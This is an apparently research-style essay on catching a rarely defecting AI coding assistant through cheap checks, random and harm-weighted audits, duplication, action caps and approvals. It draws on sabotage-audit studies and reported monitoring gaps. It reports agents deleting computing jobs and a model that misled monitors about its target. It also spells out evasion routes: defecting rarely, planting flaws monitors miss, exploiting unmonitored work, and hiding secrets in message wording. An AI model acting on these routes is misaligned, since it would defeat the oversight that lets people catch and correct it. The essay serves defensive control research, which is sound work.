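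We found no published experiment of this kind. The closest is *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities*, where models that were asked, rather than trained, to act at low rates did so more reliably when their context contained something random they could use. If trained defectors are similar, many will use something in the task to decide when to defect, and estimates based on near misses will be least reliable for those models.

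## Checking every action cheaply and some in depth

If the company can't detect a careful defector from near misses, it has to find the defections themselves. Reviewers who read a random 2% of the assistant's finished work will find one eventually, but they spend nearly all their time on harmless code. The company could use that time better by first running an inexpensive check on every action, such as a program that searches for risky patterns or a small language model that scores each task for signs of sabotage. Reviewers would then thoroughly audit the actions it flags and a random share of the rest.

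### Two routes to a thorough audit

Let r be the share of defections that the cheap check flags, and let d be the sensitivity of the thorough audit. The audit share, a, now applies only to unflagged actions. A defection reaches the thorough audit if the check flags it, which has probability r, or if the check misses it and the random draw picks it anyway, which has probability (1 − r)a. The auditor then recognises it with probability d, so the chance of catching a given defection is

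d[r + (1 − r)a]

Suppose the check flags 60% of defections, the company thoroughly audits every flagged action and 2% of the rest, and the thorough audit detects 90% of the defections it examines. The chance of catching any given defection is then 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.02), or about 55%. Using this value for a in the earlier formula, (1 − a)/a, an average of about 0.8 defections escape before the first is caught. If the company only audits a random 2% of actions, with the same 90% detection rate, about 55 escape. The defector still can't improve these averages by defecting more rarely, as long as the thorough audit clears the false alarms.

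The improvement requires fairly few extra audits. If the check also flags 1% of innocent actions, ten million actions produce about 100,000 flags, and the random share adds 198,000 audits. The total of 298,000 is about 50% more than the 200,000 needed to audit a random 2% of actions. If the company used all 298,000 audits on a random sample instead, about 36 defections would escape on average.

A 55% chance is still poor protection when one success is enough, because the first defection escapes 45% of the time.

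### When the defector plants what the check misses

The weak point is r, because it depends on what the defector plants as well as on the check. A developer might find that a check flags 60% of the back doors in a test collection, but an assistant that prefers the other 40% will face a much lower figure. The next table keeps d at 90%:

| Share of defections flagged (r) | Chance of a catch | Average escapes with a 2% random share | Average escapes with no random share |
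|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 30% | 28% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 10% | 11% | 8.4 | 10 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 36 | 110 |
| 0% | 1.8% | 55 | No limit |

The random audits are all that limits the harm when the check fails, and a failing check produces no flags to warn the manager. A manager who wanted to save money would probably still cut them first, because they make up two thirds of the audits in the example and achieve almost nothing at the top of the table.

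A defector has a strong reason to look for such failures. It can plant 55 flaws that the check never flags for every 0.8 ordinary flaws, so it gains by switching even if each unflagged flaw is worth only 1/66 as much as an ordinary one. The defector may not need to work this out, because training that penalises whatever the check flags can select for defections that the check misses.

The formula also assumes that a thorough audit is equally likely to recognise a defection whether or not the check flagged it. A flaw subtle enough to get past the check is probably harder for a reviewer to recognise too. If reviewers recognise only 30% of these flaws, and the check flags none of them, about 166 escape before the first catch instead of 55. The company should therefore set the random share based on how much harm it could tolerate if the check caught nothing, and treat the flags as extra protection.

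### Using the random share to measure the check

The company can also use the random share to estimate how much the check misses. Suppose honest mistakes leave 1,000 vulnerabilities in ten million tasks. The check flags 600 of them, and the thorough audit confirms 540. The random share contains about 8 of the other 400, and the audit confirms perhaps 7. Since the company audited one unflagged action in 50, those 7 represent about 350. The estimate of r is therefore 540/(540 + 350), or 61%. The thorough audit's sensitivity cancels out if it is the same for flagged and unflagged vulnerabilities.

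This works for honest mistakes because the company can keep counting them, whereas it would withdraw the assistant after the first confirmed defection. The result may overstate how well the check would catch defections, since nobody chose the honest mistakes to get past it.

Audits of a random share are much less informative if they find nothing. By the rule of three, after 198,000 clean audits the rate could still be as high as one in 66,000, or about 150 vulnerabilities among the unflagged actions. If the check had led to 30 confirmed vulnerabilities, r could be as low as 17%.

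### How well auditors recognise sabotage

Everything above depends on d, and the 90% in the example is generous.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent tested the models with about 700 starting instructions and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to classify the five models, and got all of them right.

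The automated agent on its own exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It correctly flagged nearly all the individual cases of sabotage by the other two, but those cases did not show up in its overall summary and average scores, partly because the benign models also misbehaved fairly often. The human auditor found the two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. A company that watched only averages would have missed them, even though the automated agent had flagged their sabotage.

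Treutlein and colleagues call these saboteurs overt because nobody had trained them to hide. Some stated their intentions in their private reasoning. They also defected often enough for a test of this size to include defections. A model that defected in one transcript in 10,000 would have only about a 19% chance of defecting at least once in 2,100 transcripts.

Auditors did far worse against a human expert trying to escape notice. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had one researcher carry out ten new AI safety experiments honestly, then repeat them with the aim of reaching a wrong conclusion. This gave 10 honest projects and 12 sabotaged ones. The researcher could distort the design, code, analysis or final report, and committed 33 separate acts of sabotage in all.

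Twenty-five auditors completed 104 audits, each of a single project. They had 90 minutes of working time per audit. They could use the full record of file changes and commands, two AI-written audits, any AI assistant they liked, and unlimited computing power to rerun experiments. They knew that half the projects were sabotaged.

Shenoy and colleagues found that auditors' suspicion was higher in a random audit of a sabotaged project than in a random audit of an honest one 59% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 50% expected from guessing. Auditors fully identified an act of sabotage in 17% of the cases where they could have found one, partly identified it in 9% and missed it in 74%. For 16 of the 33 acts, no auditor made even a partial identification.

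The figure used for d should be the rate at which auditors identify what was done, because a company can't withdraw its assistant on suspicion alone. If it acts on suspicion, it can catch about half of the sabotaged projects, but it will also accuse 31% of the honest ones. Shenoy and colleagues estimate that if only 1% of projects were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the audits with suspicion above 50% would be right. If d were 17%, the example with r at 60% would let nearly 9 defections escape before the first catch, and random auditing of 2% would let 293 escape. These figures may be somewhat pessimistic, because the sabotaged projects contained almost three acts each on average, and identifying one might expose the saboteur.

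AI auditors did at least as well as the human auditors. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the acts and ranked a sabotaged project above an honest one 73% of the time, although it could not run experiments. With so few projects, its lead could be due to chance.

Repeating an audit helps less than it would if auditors missed things independently. With half credit for partial answers, one human audit scored 22% on average and the better of two scored 34%, compared with about 39% if misses had been independent. Some acts were hard for everybody. Even after pooling every human and AI audit, Shenoy and colleagues found that 13 of the 33 acts had never been fully identified.

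The defector can also choose defections that are hard to recognise. After each sabotaged project, the researcher rated how easy the sabotage would be to catch. In the projects with the lowest ratings, no human or AI auditor even partly identified it. This result is tentative because there were only three such projects, two of them nearly identical. But if d can fall to zero for attacks that the saboteur picks, auditing a random share of actions will not limit the harm, however large the share, just as it does not limit the "pretend" action in the model of Kovařík and colleagues.

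The saboteur in the experiment had the advantage of already knowing the honest results, and so which way to push them. Researchers who tried to predict those results were fully correct only 40% of the time, so an AI saboteur working on a new question might waste effort or distort nothing. Research is probably harder to audit than code, because an experiment can mislead through a poor design that breaks no rule. The 17% is therefore not an estimate for a coding assistant, but it is a good reason to measure d instead of assuming that a careful reader will see what is wrong.

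### What developers monitor

Anthropic described a monitoring system of this kind in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, a model its staff used for long tasks. The first monitor is a Claude model that reads what an agent writes, including its reasoning. It reads all such output from the most common agent software and 5% of other output that shows signs of tool use. A second monitor also reads the prompts. It receives everything the first monitor flags, plus 25% of exchanges in which common agent software takes an action, 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use and 0.02% of all traffic.

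Each monitor flags about 1% of ordinary traffic. Further automatic filters remove most of these flags, including 95% of the second monitor's, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week.

The published test results allow a rough calculation of r for the whole system. The first monitor flagged 72% of artificial examples of misaligned reasoning, its lowest score. Suppose the second monitor recognises 90% of what it reads and the filters keep 80% of the true cases. A defection confined to one exchange would then reach a researcher 57% of the time in common agent software, but less than 3% of the time in other tool-using traffic. A defection that takes many exchanges is more likely to reach a researcher, because the second monitor samples individual exchanges and not whole transcripts. With a 25% sample, it would read at least one of ten exchanges 94% of the time.

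The figure for the filters is the least certain. Anthropic mixed five transcripts from a practice attack into a day's traffic, and the filters kept four and dropped one. With so few transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 28% to more than 99%. The filters also dropped two real incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor had flagged both, but the filters focus on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

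*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that outsiders can't judge such systems from what developers publish. Anthropic mostly reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, not how often those attacks get through the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. In effect, OpenAI has measured r on the defections that are easiest to see. A random sample of unflagged work would have included the others.

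GovAI recommends that developers publish the fraction of activity they monitor, the fraction of artificial attacks that reach human reviewers, the fraction of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. Outsiders could use the first three to estimate the chance of catching a real attack, provided the artificial attacks resemble real ones.

Even then, the estimate would not apply to a defector that knows the system's weaknesses. A tester from METR, an independent evaluator, found one approach that Anthropic's second monitor almost never flagged. Anthropic doubts that Mythos Preview knew of such weaknesses, since neither it nor earlier models named them when asked to guess. But it acknowledges that its defences rely significantly on "security by obscurity". Having capable auditors read a random share of actions doesn't depend on such secrecy, because a defector gains nothing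 from knowing that the share is 2%.

Anthropic also argues that a model that attacks once will probably attack again, giving the monitors more chances to catch it. If the model decides independently at each opportunity, then even at the rate most likely to produce exactly one attack, there is about a 63% chance that it makes either no attack or at least two. But more than half of that 63% comes from cases with no attack. When the model does attack, it attacks exactly once about 58% of the time, and this share rises as the rate falls. The argument is therefore weak for a model that attacks very rarely, and the priority is still to improve the chance of catching a single attack.

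### Gaps in coverage

A monitor can't flag actions it never receives. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's summary of Anthropic's later report, gives sampling rates similar to those in April. It also describes an agent that deleted many jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Logging and monitoring didn't cover the employee who started the agent or the agents it created. Staff learned of the deletion from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

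If half of the assistant's work is unmonitored and the assistant can't tell which half, the chance of catching each defection in the main example falls from 55% to 27%, and an average of 2.7 defections escape before the first catch instead of 0.8. If it can tell, it can defect indefinitely in the unmonitored half. Anthropic says a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some gaps in the company's monitoring coverage.

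The check on every action can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned them off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. A later search of the stored conversations found no worrying misuse. These classifiers look for dangerous requests from people, not defections by the model, but a sabotage check could fail in the same way. A separate random audit of 0.02% of the conversations would have covered about 26,600, and the auditors could have noticed that the classifiers had left no results.

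Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for more cybersecurity incidents like the four described earlier also had two stages. A mechanical scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic could narrow the search mechanically because it knew what trace the behaviour would leave, whereas a planted vulnerability has no comparable marker to scan for.

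Anthropic also tested whether newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have caught three of the incidents. They would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because they concluded from the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. A check that relies on the model's own account of its actions may therefore have a low r when that account is wrong.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, until these incidents, the company had mostly reviewed its evaluations by running automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards. By the end of August it had extended monitoring to most internal use of its most advanced agents. The same account describes a failure at the thorough stage, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated flags on faulty training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use. Pressure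 to clear a long queue of mostly innocent flags may well lower d in the same way.

### Cost, privacy and delay

Shenoy and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for each thorough audit. At that rate, the 298,000 in the main example would take one person about 250 years of full-time work. People can't do this, so an AI auditor would have to read most of the flags and most of the random share. The company then has to trust that auditor or find another way to check it.

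People could still read a small random sample of the unflagged transcripts. Fifty a week come to 2,600 a year, and finding no defections among them would rule out only defection rates above about one in 870, even if the readers missed nothing. A sample this small is useful mainly for finding common kinds of failure that the automatic stages overlook.

The random audits also intrude more on customers than the flagged ones. A flag gives the company some reason to look at a customer's work, but nearly all of the 198,000 random audits expose work in which nothing is wrong. Both kinds of audit need stored records, and some customers have agreements that the developer will keep none. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because it has caught some attacks only by comparing many requests over time. To avoid auditing customers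 at random, a company could draw the random audits from its own staff's work, but it would learn little about an assistant that behaves differently with customers.

A backlog of thorough audits can cancel most of the benefit. If the assistant completes a million tasks a day and defects once in 10,000, a week's wait for an audit adds about 700 defections to the average of 0.8 escapes. The company can shorten the wait by suspending the assistant whenever an action is flagged, but if 1% of innocent actions are flagged, that would mean 10,000 suspensions a day.

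Some checks run before an action takes effect. After the July incidents, Anthropic introduced a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Such a check can prevent harm only from the defections it recognises. Random audits can prevent harm from the defections it misses only if the company delays the actions selected for audit until someone has reviewed them.

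## Arranging work so that a few defections do little harm

Even with perfect reviewers, a random 2% audit misses a single defection 98% of the time, but if there are 342 defections, the chance that it misses them all is below one in 1,000. The company can't improve these odds much without reading far more, but it may be able to change how many defections it takes to do serious harm. If the assistant needed 342 successful defections to achieve anything, it would gain nothing by defecting rarely, and a modest audit would be enough. People who store files, audit elections and check accounts already use this relation between the number of violations and the harm they do.

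### Files that survive small losses

A business that pays an outside firm to store its archives wants to know that the files are still there. The firm may hide a data loss to protect its reputation, or delete data that nobody reads so that it can sell the space twice. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, devised a way for the customer to check a file without fetching it back. The customer calculates a short tag for each block before handing the file over, and later asks for a proof that combines randomly chosen blocks with their tags. The firm can't produce this proof without those blocks.

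*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* gives the example of a file with 10,000 blocks stored on a server. If the server has corrupted 1% of the blocks, checking 460 at random has a better than 99% chance of detecting it. Checking 460 would also be enough for a file of ten million blocks if 1% were corrupted. But if only one of the 10,000 blocks is corrupted, the check has a 4.6% chance of finding it, even though changing a single bit can destroy an encrypted file.

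The customer can get around this by storing the file in a form that tolerates small losses, for example with Reed–Solomon coding, a standard method. Suppose a file consists of two numbers, 3 and 5. A straight line that passes through 3 at position 1 and 5 at position 2 reaches 7 at position 3 and 9 at position 4. The customer stores all four numbers, and any two of them determine the line, which gives the other two. A file of k numbers works the same way, with a polynomial with k coefficients in place of the line. The customer stores 2k points on the polynomial's curve, and any k of them restore the file.

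With the coding, an attacker has to destroy more than half of the pieces to make any data unrecoverable. Each random check then has at least an even chance of hitting a missing piece, so the chance that 30 checks all miss is below (1/2)³⁰, which is less than one in a billion. Without the coding, the attacker could cause a permanent loss by destroying one piece out of 10,000, and 30 checks would miss it 99.7% of the time.

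*Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (2018) applies this to blockchains, which are shared ledgers too large for many users to download in full. The publisher of a block could hide an invalid transaction by withholding a few bytes. If the data must be in coded form, the publisher has to withhold more than half of it to hide the transaction, and users who each request a few random pieces will notice.

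The publisher does the coding and could do it wrongly, in which case even a large majority of the pieces would not be enough to restore the data. With the simple code, nobody can prove this error without sending all the data. The scheme therefore arranges the pieces in a square and codes each row and column separately, so that one faulty row or column is enough to prove the error. The drawback is that an attacker can block recovery by withholding only about a quarter of the pieces, so it takes about 73 checks to give the same assurance that 30 gave with the simple code.

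*PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) combines an error-correcting code with hidden check blocks called sentinels, which the server can't tell from the rest of the encrypted file. The code repairs small damage that the sentinels would probably miss, such as three random corrupted bits. If the server corrupts 20% of the file, the code probably can't repair it, but each sentinel has a one-in-five chance of detecting the corruption, and a hundred sentinels would all miss it about once in five billion times. The coded file is typically about 15% larger than the original, so this takes much less storage than keeping a second copy.

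Ateniese and colleagues point out that an attack succeeds only if it does damage and also escapes detection:

P(attack) = P(damage) × (1 − P(detect))

A model facing a fixed test suite had a similar product to maximise, and did best by defecting at a low rate. Coding removes that option because the small attacks that escape detection do no damage. Ateniese and colleagues report that, with reasonable settings, coding improves the guarantee from about one in 100 to one in ten billion.

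This depends on the attacker not knowing which blocks are coded together. Coding a large file as a single unit is slow, so practical systems divide it into groups. Suppose 10,000 blocks are divided into 100 groups, each with 100 data blocks and 8 added check blocks. An attacker who knows the groups can permanently destroy data by deleting nine blocks from one of them, and an audit that samples 460 blocks will miss all nine deletions about 68% of the time. Ateniese and colleagues therefore form the groups at random, then encrypt and shuffle the check blocks. If the attacker deletes nine blocks without knowing the groups, they will almost never all be from the same one.

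### Elections and the fewest votes that matter

Election officials don't have to find every fraudulent vote to confirm who won. They only need to rule out that there were enough to change the winner. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes an audit in which officials draw paper ballots at random and compare each with the voting system's record of it. They continue until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won, or until they have counted every ballot by hand. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that they stop before a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong, whether because of a software bug or deliberate fraud.

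In one of their examples, 10,000 people vote and the reported result is 4,000 to 3,500. Switching one vote from the loser to the winner changes the gap by two, so a fraudster who reversed the outcome this way must have altered at least 250 ballots, or 2.5% of the total. A random sample of 96 ballots would miss all of them about 9% of the time, which is within a risk limit of 10%.

Lindeman and Stark's rule also gives 96 ballots. If the sample contains no discrepancies, officials can stop after checking 4.8/m ballots, where m is the winner's lead as a share of all ballots cast (5% here). A lead of 1% requires 480 ballots and a lead of 0.2% requires 2,400, regardless of how many people voted.

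If officials find a discrepancy, they examine more ballots. In the example, each ballot on which the system overstated the winner's lead by one vote adds 28 ballots to the required sample, and each vote it switched from a loser to the winner adds 140. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, the officials count every ballot by hand, and their count replaces the reported one. Merced County, California, checked a mayoral election this way in 2011. The leading candidate was ahead by 192 votes on 7,120 ballots. Officials examined 198 ballots, found no discrepancies, and confirmed the results of the mayoral contest and a council contest from the same sample.

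The method works only if the paper ballots are trustworthy. Lindeman and Stark warn that the audit "might be mere theater" without good evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots.

An AI company can borrow this method when a decision depends on a total. Suppose an assistant labels 10,000 logged conversations as harmful or harmless, and the company will release a new model only if at most 5% are harmful. The assistant reports 2%. If the true figure is above 5%, the assistant must have mislabelled more than 300 conversations, and reviewers who reread 99 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the assistant reports 4.9%, about ten false labels could hide a true figure above 5%, and reviewers would have to reread about 2,600 conversations for the same chance of finding one. The company could announce in advance that it will accept a reported figure of 2% or less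 after the small check, and require the large check for anything between 2% and 5%. Reviewers would then do the large check whenever a few false labels could change the release decision.

### Sampling money instead of entries

Some entries in financial accounts matter far more than others. Auditors address this with *monetary-unit sampling*, in which they treat every dollar in the accounts as a separate unit, draw dollars at random and examine the entries that contain them. As HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling* explains, an entry of $1,000 is therefore four times as likely to be selected as one of $250. National Academies Press' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the method to Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, who presented it to statisticians in 1963.

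Suppose a company's accounts record $10 million in 20,000 entries, and $100,000 of it is fictitious. Each randomly drawn dollar has a 1% chance of being fictitious, so 299 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one fictitious dollar. This is true whether the fraudster invented one entry of $100,000 or a thousand entries of $100. If the auditor instead drew 299 entries, each equally likely to be chosen, the auditor would miss the single $100,000 entry more than 98% of the time.

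An auditor is more likely to find an error of a given size if the record is only partly false. A $400,000 record that should be $300,000 contains the same $100,000 error, but each draw has a 4% chance of landing on that record. The error can't exceed the recorded amount, so the chance that a draw lands on a false record is always at least the total error divided by the total recorded.

This guarantee covers only overstatements. The sample will almost never include a $100,000 debt recorded as $100, and it can't include an entry recorded as zero, so auditors have to examine zero entries separately.

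### Auditing in proportion to possible harm

An AI company can apply the same idea by estimating the most harm that a defection could do in each action. It would then audit a payment system more often than a script that renames files. For audits during use, the right share follows from the earlier result that an average of (1 − a)/a defections escape before the first catch. If each could do harm h, the expected undetected harm is h(1 − a)/a. To hold this at some tolerable level c, the company should set

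a = h/(h + c)

for each action. When h is much smaller than c, this is almost proportional to h, as in monetary-unit sampling. When h is much larger than c, the company reviews nearly every such action.

With these shares, the assistant can't gain by choosing one kind of task over another or by mixing them. If it can expect to do c more harm from here on, then a defection that does harm h escapes with probability c/(h + c). The expected harm is h + c if the defection escapes, so the average over both outcomes is still c.

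For example, let the assistant complete 9.9 million ordinary tasks, where a flaw does one unit of harm, and 100,000 sensitive ones, where it does 100. The company can afford about 200,000 reviews:

| Audit | Ordinary tasks read | Sensitive tasks read | Worst-case undetected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of everything | 2% | 2% | 4,900 |
| Weighted by harm | 1.4% | 59% | 69 |

Under the uniform audit, a defector would plant flaws only in sensitive tasks, and an average of 49 flaws would go undetected. Weighting the audit cuts the harm by a factor of about 70 with the same number of reviews.

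This assumes that the company can judge a task's potential harm beforehand. An accountant knows that an item can't be overstated by more than its recorded amount, but a coding task has no such stated limit on harm. If the company rates a task at one unit when a flaw there could do 100, it reads only 1.4% of such tasks, and a defector that concentrates on them does 6,900 units of undetected harm on average, which is worse than under the uniform audit. A small change to a logging library might look trivial until another team builds it into a login system. The assistant may notice this first, since it is the one reading the code.

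Developers already make rough judgements of this kind. In a study of AI agents, Anthropic scored the risk of each action an agent took through a software tool from 1 to 10, according to the news post *Anthropic Reveals How Autonomous AI Agents Really Are In The Wild*. The company would still have to convert such scores into amounts of harm, because an action that scores 10 could easily be a million times as dangerous as one that scores 1. It should also rate doubtful tasks high and never rate a task at zero.

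The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every flaw they read, and it counts only the defections that escape detection. If the harm is immediate, reviewers have to check the action before it takes effect.

### Giving the same task to several copies

The simplest counterpart to coded storage is to have two copies of the assistant do each task separately and compare the results. If each copy defects independently on one task in 1,000, both will defect on the same task once in a million tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, the chance of this happening even once is about 1%. About 20 of those tasks will have one honest answer and one dishonest one, and reviewers can investigate the ones where the answers disagree.

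The assistant thus exposes itself about 2,000 times for every task on which both copies defect. If it lowers its rate to one in 10,000, that number rises to about 20,000. A low rate is now the worst choice for a defector that wants a flaw to get through. Joint defections would outnumber exposures only if it defected on most tasks, and then an ordinary audit would catch it almost at once.

Giving two copies of the model the same task helps only if somebody can compare their results. Two honest copies should usually agree on whether a conversation is harmful, but they will rarely write the same program. The company could run both programs on the same inputs, but a planted vulnerability usually does nothing until an attacker supplies an unusual input. It could also compare narrower choices, such as which method each copy picked for scrambling passwords. For most code, though, honest copies would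 disagree so often that disagreement would be a weak sign of sabotage.

A more serious objection is that copies of one model may defect on the same tasks. If the model uses a checksum of its instructions to decide when to defect, both copies would defect on exactly the same tasks, and comparing their answers would reveal nothing. The company can defeat that trigger by wording the task differently for each copy, so that the checksums no longer match. Rewording doesn't help if both copies defect whenever they see a login system. Then only a model with different training could give an independent answer, and even two companies' models might respond to the same opportunity in the same way. Before relying on duplication, the company should measure how often the copies make the same mistakes, though honest mistakes may coincide less often than deliberate defections.

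Duplicating every task also doubles the computation, whereas Juels and Kaliski could protect a file with about 15% more storage because the check blocks can be computed from the data. No comparable formula can derive one program from nine others, so the company generally has to repeat the whole task.

Duplicating only a random 2% of tasks would save money, but that is an ordinary sampled audit with a second copy as the reviewer. Duplicating all of the sensitive tasks and few of the others makes more sense. As with the groups of blocks in a stored file, the assistant shouldn't be able to tell which tasks another copy is also doing, because a copy that knew it was working alone could defect without risking a disagreement.

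### Limiting what one action can do

A company can often limit the harm from each defection without repeating any work. Suppose an assistant pays suppliers' invoices and could steal up to $100,000 in a single payment. An audit of a random 2% of payments has a 98% chance of missing that theft. If the company caps each payment at $100, the assistant needs 1,000 false payments to steal the same amount, and the chance that the audit misses all of them is about one in 600 million. On average, the assistant would steal $4,900 before making a false payment that the audit catches.

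The same reasoning supports letting a coding assistant change only the files that a task requires, or delete only a few computing jobs at a time. Under such limits, a model would need many small defections to do serious harm, and sampled audits handle that kind of threat well. The drawback is that honest work sometimes needs a large payment or a change to many files, and somebody then has to grant an exception.

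Limits on single actions fail if small actions can together do much more harm than the sum of what each does alone. For example, an assistant might use several permitted changes to give itself wider permissions, after which the limit no longer applies. The company therefore has to treat changes to permissions, logs and the limits themselves as highly sensitive, however small they look.

The company should also keep the ability to undo what the assistant has done. With a 2% audit, 49 flaws have already escaped by the time of the first catch. The company can then reread the assistant's whole log, much as an election official would count every ballot by hand. If the reviewers recognise 90% of the flaws they read, they would find about 44 of the 49 and miss about five. A lower defection rate gives them more to reread. At one defection in 10,000 actions, the log would hold about 500,000 actions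 by the first catch. The repair also comes too late for any flaw that an attacker has already used.

### Approval before irreversible actions

The company can require approval before any action it can't undo. This may be practical because such actions seem to be rare. *Anthropic Reveals How Autonomous AI Agents Really Are In The Wild* describes a study in which only about 0.8% of agents' actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of actions.

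If 0.8% of ten million actions were irreversible and each of those needed approval, people would have to review 80,000 requests. This would take one person nearly four years of full-time work at five minutes per request, or about 67 years at 90 minutes per request. People could therefore give every irreversible action a quick look but not a thorough audit.

How well approval protects the company depends on how often approvers recognise a defection. If they recognise 90% of defections, a single dangerous attempt succeeds 10% of the time, compared with 98% under a 2% audit. In the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, human auditors fully identified 17% of the acts of sabotage. If approvers do only as well, the attempt succeeds 83% of the time. The company can help approvers by asking for approval less often, so that they have more time for each request.

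Requiring approval for irreversible actions also means deciding which actions are irreversible, which depends on their consequences. A planted vulnerability can do irreversible harm even if a programmer can remove it in minutes, because nobody can undo a theft that it made possible. An assistant could therefore avoid every action on the approval list and do its damage through ordinary code.

### Secrets

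None of the repair methods can make a leaked secret private again. The company can replace a leaked password, but it can't make strangers forget a patient's medical records or the design of a weapon. As in the earlier case of a defector that needs only one success, a single leak can do the harm, and an audit that finds it a week later does little to undo it.

Redundancy makes leaks more likely. If any half of a file's coded pieces can restore it, a thief needs to steal only half of them. Encryption helps only if the thief doesn't also have the key. Similarly, if five copies of an assistant all work on a confidential document, and each has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about five in 10,000. A company that duplicates its most sensitive tasks to protect them from sabotage therefore gives more copies the chance to leak their contents.

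Limits on single actions work only if the secret is large. A model's weights may take up hundreds of gigabytes, so a cap on the amount of data that can leave the system would slow their theft and give audits time to catch it. The cap would not stop an assistant from leaking a password, which fits in one line of an email. Approval of outgoing messages would stop an obvious leak, but an assistant could hide a password in the wording of a harmless-looking reply. The company does better to keep the secret from the assistant wherever the work allows it, for example by having the assistant test payment software on invented card numbers instead of real ones.
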